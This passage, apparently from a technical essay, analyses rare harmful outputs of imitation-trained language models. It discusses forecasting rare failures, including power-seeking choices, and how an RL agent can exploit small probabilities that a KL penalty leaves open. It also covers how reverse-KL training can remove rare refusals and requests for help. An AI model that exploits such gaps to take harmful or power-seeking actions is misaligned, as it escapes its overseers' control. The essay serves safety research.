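A model that usually imitates people well may still do something harmful very rarely. If each answer independently has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful answer among $n$ is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\approx 1-e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, this gives:

| Answers | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
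|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

To keep the chance below 1 per cent over a billion answers, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

Log loss imposes almost no penalty on a model for assigning a tiny probability to a harmful answer that people never give. Reducing that probability from one in a million to zero lowers the loss by only a millionth of a nat per answer. If people do give the harmful answer occasionally, even a perfect predictor would give it at the same rate, so only the difference between the model's rate and people's rate is due to the spread.

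Most misplaced probability probably produces nonsense, since a harmful plan needs many suitable tokens in a row. But a predictor may need only one unlikely step to start such a plan and then continue it coherently, just as Ott and colleagues' translation model kept copying once it had started.

Truncation helps only if the harmful answer contains a very unlikely token. An answer that depends on ten tokens, each with a probability of one quarter, has a total probability of about one in a million. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would keep all ten tokens. Because it renormalises the remaining probabilities, it could make the answer almost three times as likely.

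### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

Developers can test far fewer queries than users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that don't appear in a small test. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows some harmful behaviour, instead of recording only whether one answer did. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries.

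Their method assumes that $-\log p$ falls as a power of $n$, where $p$ is the probability that the most dangerous of $n$ queries produces the behaviour. For example, suppose this probability is one in a million for the worst query in 100, and one in ten thousand for the worst in 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied $-\log p$ by two thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the probability will be about 0.2 per cent for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

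They applied this to requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful text. They tested two Claude models and the base models behind them, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the probability 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

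In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. They forecast whether any query would produce the term more than half the time, and were right in 75 per cent of cases. They also forecast how often 100,000 system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. These choices may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

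Testing many different queries matters because rare failures can be concentrated in a few of them. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 queries. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the developer has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If instead one query in a million always produces a harmful answer, users face the same overall risk, but the developer's chance of finding one falls to 0.1 per cent.

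These experiments use real language models, but they don't show that mass covering causes the rare failures. Jones and colleagues didn't compare the models' probabilities with those of people. Their forecasts also extend to at most a thousand times as many queries as the test used, and they assume that users' queries resemble the test queries, which won't hold when people change their queries to look for a weakness.

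### When another objective uses the predictor

An unlikely action becomes more dangerous if something selects for it, as reinforcement learning can. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model can't reliably control an advanced agent if that model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. Such a predictor averages over every explanation still consistent with its evidence, so in unfamiliar situations it gives some probability to actions the person would not take, and the agent can exploit them. This spread comes from limited evidence, so more capacity alone wouldn't remove it.

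The formula for the optimum in reinforcement learning shows that the protection can be weak. If the predictor gives a harmful action a probability of one in a million, a reward advantage of $\beta\ln 10^6$, or $13.8\beta$, is enough to make it as likely as an action whose predicted probability was close to one. With $\beta=0.001$, this advantage is only 0.014. If the penalty were measured against a person who would never take the action, no finite reward would make the action possible.

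That paper's main argument is mathematical. The paper also reports training a language model with reinforcement learning and finding evidence that the mathematical result is plausibly relevant in practice, though it describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. It proposes a different constraint, under which the agent avoids anything the trusted person *might not* do.

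### Rare conduct worth keeping

Reverse-KL training puts less pressure on an imitator to cover everything people do, but the imitator may then drop important behaviour. For example, if people refuse a request or stop to ask for help 1 per cent of the time in a given context, an imitator that never does either has a reverse KL of only 0.01 nats. Forward KL penalises such omissions more heavily. It is 0.08 nats for an imitator that cuts the probability of these responses from 1 per cent to one in a million.

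Giving some probability to asking for help isn't enough if the imitator can't identify the cases where help is needed. Suppose 1 per cent of cases are risky, and the imitator can't distinguish them from ordinary ones. The table shows how often people and the two imitators ask for help.

| | Risky cases | Ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 0.01% |
| Forward-KL imitator | 1% | 1% |
| Reverse-KL imitator | 0.01% | 0.01% |

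The forward-KL imitator asks for help as often as people do overall, but nearly always at the wrong time. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would stop it from asking at all. The reverse-KL imitator almost never asks, even without nucleus sampling. The reverse-KL imitator and the forward-KL imitator with nucleus sampling would each go ahead without asking in at least 99 per cent of the risky cases.

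Ke and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL does not explicitly penalise leaving out part of what the expert does, and they recommend it for tasks where the dominant behaviour is the desirable one. No published experiment seems to test whether reverse KL makes language models refuse or ask for help less often. The closest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, whose student model lost much of its teacher's uncertainty on mathematics problems. Their remedy might not protect rare refusals, because it adds forward KL only where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8 nats. A teacher that refuses 1 per cent of the time and otherwise gives one standard reply has an entropy of 0.06 nats.
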